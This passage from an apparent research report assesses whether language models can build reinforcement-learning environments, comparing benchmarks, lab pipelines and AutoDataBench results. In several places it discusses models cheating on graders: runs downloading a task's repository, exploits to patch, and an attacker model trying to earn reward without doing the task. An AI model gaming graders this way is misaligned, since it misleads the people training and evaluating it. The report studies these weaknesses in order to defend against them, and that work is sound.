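Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

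### Component by component

The table matches each part of environment building with the benchmark task most like it.

| Component | Nearest benchmark task | What it shares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Terminal-Bench: configure or repair software in a container | Linux administration | Isolation, network rules, running thousands of copies |
| Dependencies | Multi-Docker-Eval: build an image that reproduces a bug | Most of the step | Finding the bug and its tests; keeping the image working later |
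| Task instances | AutoDataBench: write one new task | Instruction, environment, grader, difficulty | Choosing the subject and format; variety across a large set |
| Grader | SWEPatchTest: write tests from an issue | Tests must judge solutions their author hasn't seen | Writing the instruction; resisting deliberate attacks |
| Test runs | RE-Bench: run experiments to improve a score | Planning runs within a budget, reading logs | Asking whether the score itself is wrong |
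| Patching exploits | SWE-bench: fix a reported fault | Tracing a fault and changing code | Finding the exploit; keeping unfamiliar honest solutions valid |
| Repairing finished sets | SWE-Bench Pro: change unfamiliar code to meet a request | Understanding someone else's code and tests | Deciding whether the instruction or the test is at fault |

The benchmarks in the rows for dependencies, task instances and graders test nearly the same work that a builder does, and models score far below 99% on them. For the other rows, the closest benchmark tests the programming but not the decision about what the program should do.

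### Whether benchmark scores predict environment building

Inferring from high benchmark scores that a language model can build an environment requires assuming that the scores reflect real programming ability, that environment building is mostly programming, that the model can tell when its work is correct, and that no step still needs a person.

There is good evidence that the programming ability is real. SWE-Bench Pro V2 blocks network access and grades solutions in a fresh container, which rules out the easiest ways of cheating. Even with network access, only 25 of Opus 5's 642 runs downloaded the task's own repository. Models could still have memorized some fixes during training, because the fixes are older than the models. Memorization is less likely to explain the scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose maintainers removed tasks with public solutions.

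Much of environment building is ordinary programming, and laboratories already use agents for it. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), agents find a function in a repository, turn its observable behaviour into a specification, and build the environment and tests. To create longer tasks, they repeatedly add requirements and connections between components. A coding agent then attempts each task four times.

*CodeMidas* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that starts from source code alone, without an issue or pull request. An agent looks for functions that outside code can call and whose results a test can observe. It then writes the instruction, adapts the code, and keeps the original implementation for the reference solution. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) instead has a model rewrite an existing command-line task. The model must change the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and container together, so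 it can't produce a "new" task just by rewording the request.

DeepSeek is also strengthening its model's ability to construct and check tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which several specialised agents build an environment and others attempt the task. A separate inspector checks the environment and the attempts for factual errors, exploits, and mismatches between the instruction and the grader.

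Agents can also build more than small coding tasks. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) reports that coding agents, starting from one general prompt, rewrote whole game simulators to run faster. They also built a simulator of a Pokémon card game from rules collected on the web. These environments are for conventional reinforcement learning rather than for language models. Rewriting an existing simulator is also easier to check, because the new version should behave like the old one.

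These pipelines are strong evidence that models can do much of the construction. But people designed the pipelines, choosing the sources, the task format, the checks and the criteria for keeping a task. A model that works within such a pipeline has a smaller job than one that must decide what to build and how to tell whether it works.

The results also depend heavily on how the environments are checked. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents could carry out only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-generated web environments. Fixed rules caught simple structural errors but missed faults that prevented agents from completing a task, and a single review by a model still missed many of these faults. Training on the unchecked environments worked poorly because many failures came from the environment rather than the agent.

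*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) gives a more favourable result for computer-use tasks generated by open models. Every task was solved by at least one of the agents tested, and the three models that had helped create the tasks solved over 95% between them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 60% of attempts, so the tasks weren't trivial. However, these results don't show whether the graders judge other solutions correctly.

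A builder therefore can't easily tell when the work is correct. A programmer fixing a bug can run the program and see whether the fault is gone. Dan and colleagues found that, for three open-weight models, testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task. The builder of a grader can also run it, but only on existing solutions. The grader must also correctly score solutions that nobody has written yet, and when it scores one incorrectly, the reward still looks normal.

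After the usual before-and-after check, the pipeline in *UI-Mate* (2026) therefore has a separate stage that tests and repairs the grader against the instruction.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, but only 9.21% of the test suites it wrote for SWEPatchTest classified every patch correctly. The two scores aren't on the same scale, but Opus 5 solved more of SWE-Bench Pro V2 than GPT-5.6 Sol and did no better on SWEPatchTest. A high score at solving tasks is therefore little help in choosing a model to write graders.

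Expert builders also make silent errors. In an early version of Luo and colleagues' scoring software, a judge gave a new task full marks, but the software recorded zero because the judge's answer used an unexpected field name. Luo and colleagues now reject answers with the wrong fields, because accepting a few alternative names would have hidden the next error.

The evidence is less clear on how much human review environment building still needs. The engineers who spent 404 hours ruling on flags for SWE-Bench Pro V2 rejected many of the audits' claims. In OpenAI's audit of the original benchmark, the engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' labels in 74% of cases. The agents' review cleared 86 of the flagged tasks, but "not broken" was not the most common human label for any flagged task, so the agents were too lenient by the engineers' standard.

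That standard also has errors. Dan and colleagues report that engineers corrected four tasks in response to flags that a later review rejected. Some disputes have no factual answer, such as whether a careful programmer should have inferred an unstated requirement. A model can argue either side, but at present a person usually has to decide what the task should teach.

Some of the evidence against the models is also old. The tests of EnvAgent used GPT-4.1 and similarly dated models, and the first hacker-fixer loop used Gemini 3 Flash for both roles. Such results can go out of date quickly. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026) solved 23.6% of the tasks, Opus 5 (July) solved 53.9%, and Opus 5.5 (September) solved 64.8%. SWEPatchTest used much newer models, so it is better evidence of a continuing weakness, but none was as recent as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2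 Astra.

### AutoDataBench

AutoDataBench tests whether an agent can write a usable training task. Luo and colleagues give the agent an existing task and the records of six attempts at it by DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model they want to improve. The agent has 45 minutes to write one new task in the same format, with an instruction, environment and grader. A different *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well agents choose training data when everything else about the training is fixed.

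During that time, it can search the web, run its own reference solution and try the task on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It may not call any other model. The 24 original tasks come equally from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a related set of scientific tasks, and AutomationBench, a set of office tasks in simulated applications.

DeepSeek V4 Pro then attempts the new task six times. The score has three parts:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

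The gate is 0 if Claude Opus 5, acting as judge, finds any of eight defects, such as a grader that never checks the answer or a task that only changes the names and numbers in the original. Otherwise it is 1. Difficulty is 1 if DeepSeek V4 Pro passes the new task one to four times, and 0 otherwise.

Quality measures whether the new task exercises the same weaknesses as the original. Before the agent starts, Opus 5 reads the six attempts and lists the decisions where DeepSeek V4 Pro failed, went off course or could easily have gone wrong. One such decision is how to choose between two conflicting sources. The agent never sees this list. If it has *N* decisions, then

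quality = min(1, decisions covered ÷ ⌈0.6*N*⌉)

The brackets mean rounding up, so covering three out of five decisions earns full marks. Luo and colleagues don't require full coverage because, in an early run, every new task that covered the whole list was a near-copy of the original.

Kimi K3 wrote one of the successful tasks by revising an existing one. The original required the agent to find a customer's email and post a summary to a Slack channel. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed every time, so the task was useless for training. Kimi K3 kept the tools but changed the task to listing the critical incidents still open at 7 a.m., which required checking whether later emails had closed earlier alerts. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed this version in two of six attempts.

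Most attempts to write a task failed. The table gives the averages over two attempts per original task.

| Author of the new tasks | In the difficulty range | Of those, no disqualifying defect | Score, out of 1 | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100% | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100% | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.130 | $18.69 |
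| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.097 | $4.81 |

Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each solve more than 95% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 under a similar time limit of 50 minutes. Solving a supplied task and writing a useful new one are evidently different abilities, or at least take very different amounts of time. The ranking of the five models means little, because each produced only 5 to 10 usable tasks in 48 tries and the ranking changed completely between the three sets.

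The main problem was setting the right difficulty. Luo and colleagues found cases in all five models' authoring records where the agent added a hidden complication, then explained it in the instruction to be fair to the solver, which removed the difficulty. Some agents guessed a pass rate from one trial, made a large change based on it and delivered the new version without testing it. Others spent so long reading old attempts or perfecting a reference solution that they had little time left for calibration.

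The agents routinely tested their graders on wrong answers, but they didn't check that the graders enforced everything they were supposed to, or that they still produced a score when an attempt failed.

Kimi K3 did considerably better with 180 minutes and its highest reasoning setting, scoring 0.541, and about three in five attempts produced a usable task. The cost per usable task barely changed, at $12.62. Luo and colleagues changed the time and the reasoning setting together, so the gain can't be attributed to time alone. But a longer session does let the agent try its task on the target model, which is the only reliable way to find the pass rate, and then adjust the task.

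Even the most expensive author's cost of $27.69 is far below the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for most commercial tasks. This figure excludes the cost of the trial runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the six official attempts and the judge. Still, a laboratory could afford to discard four out of five tasks if it could reliably identify the good one.

AutoDataBench doesn't fully test that last step. None of its eight defects is a grader that rejects correct work, and such a grader can even improve a task's score. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a new task correctly every time, but the grader rejects half of the solutions at random. The task then has an 88% chance of falling in the accepted difficulty range, although it is too easy.

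The job is also narrower than building an environment. Luo and colleagues call it the simplest form of data production they could define, because the agent has an example to follow and doesn't have to invent a subject or format. They didn't test any Claude or GPT-6 models as authors, so the scores don't show what the strongest models could do in late 2026.

### How to score the whole job

A fuller test would give the builder a repository, a description of the behaviour the task should teach, and a budget for time, model calls and trial rollouts. The builder would have to produce the image, instruction, reference solution and grader. According to Li and colleagues, actions must have valid effects, the agent must be able to carry out the task, a solution must exist, and the grader must give the correct reward.

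The examiner would first rebuild the image and repeat the usual checks, including a blind attempt by a person.

The examiner would test the grader by running it on a private collection of correct and wrong solutions. For the configuration-file task, the collection could include the rewrite without split_lines, which should pass, and the patch that works only for "app.conf", which should fail.

A collection of this kind works only if the examiner fixes the required behaviour in advance. If builders could choose any task, someone would have to write and judge new solutions for each one. That would test more of the job but take much more work.

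Suppose the examiner has 30 correct and 60 wrong solutions, and the builder's grader accepts 27 of the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones. The grader rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 5% of wrong work. If 20% of a model's attempts are correct, about 18% of the rewards would go to wrong solutions. This share is more useful to report than the percentage of correct verdicts, because it shows how much training would reinforce wrong solutions.

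A grader that rejected all 60 wrong solutions could still have an underlying false-accept rate as high as 5%. The test therefore also needs an attacker, a strong model with a fixed number of attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. The examiner should report the attacker's success rate separately, since even a rare exploit can spread during training.

The examiner would also run the target model on the task and compare the builder's grades with those from a trusted grader or people. It would use the true pass rate, rather than the one from the builder's grader, to decide whether the task was at a useful difficulty. This would catch the random grader that AutoDataBench could reward.

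Human engineers should take the same test with the same budget, much as METR did for RE-Bench. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, only 17 of the 39 participating engineers had a task in the final set, so a model could fail often and still match a typical engineer. The collection of solutions would have to stay private, because a builder who had seen it could write a grader that judged only those solutions correctly.
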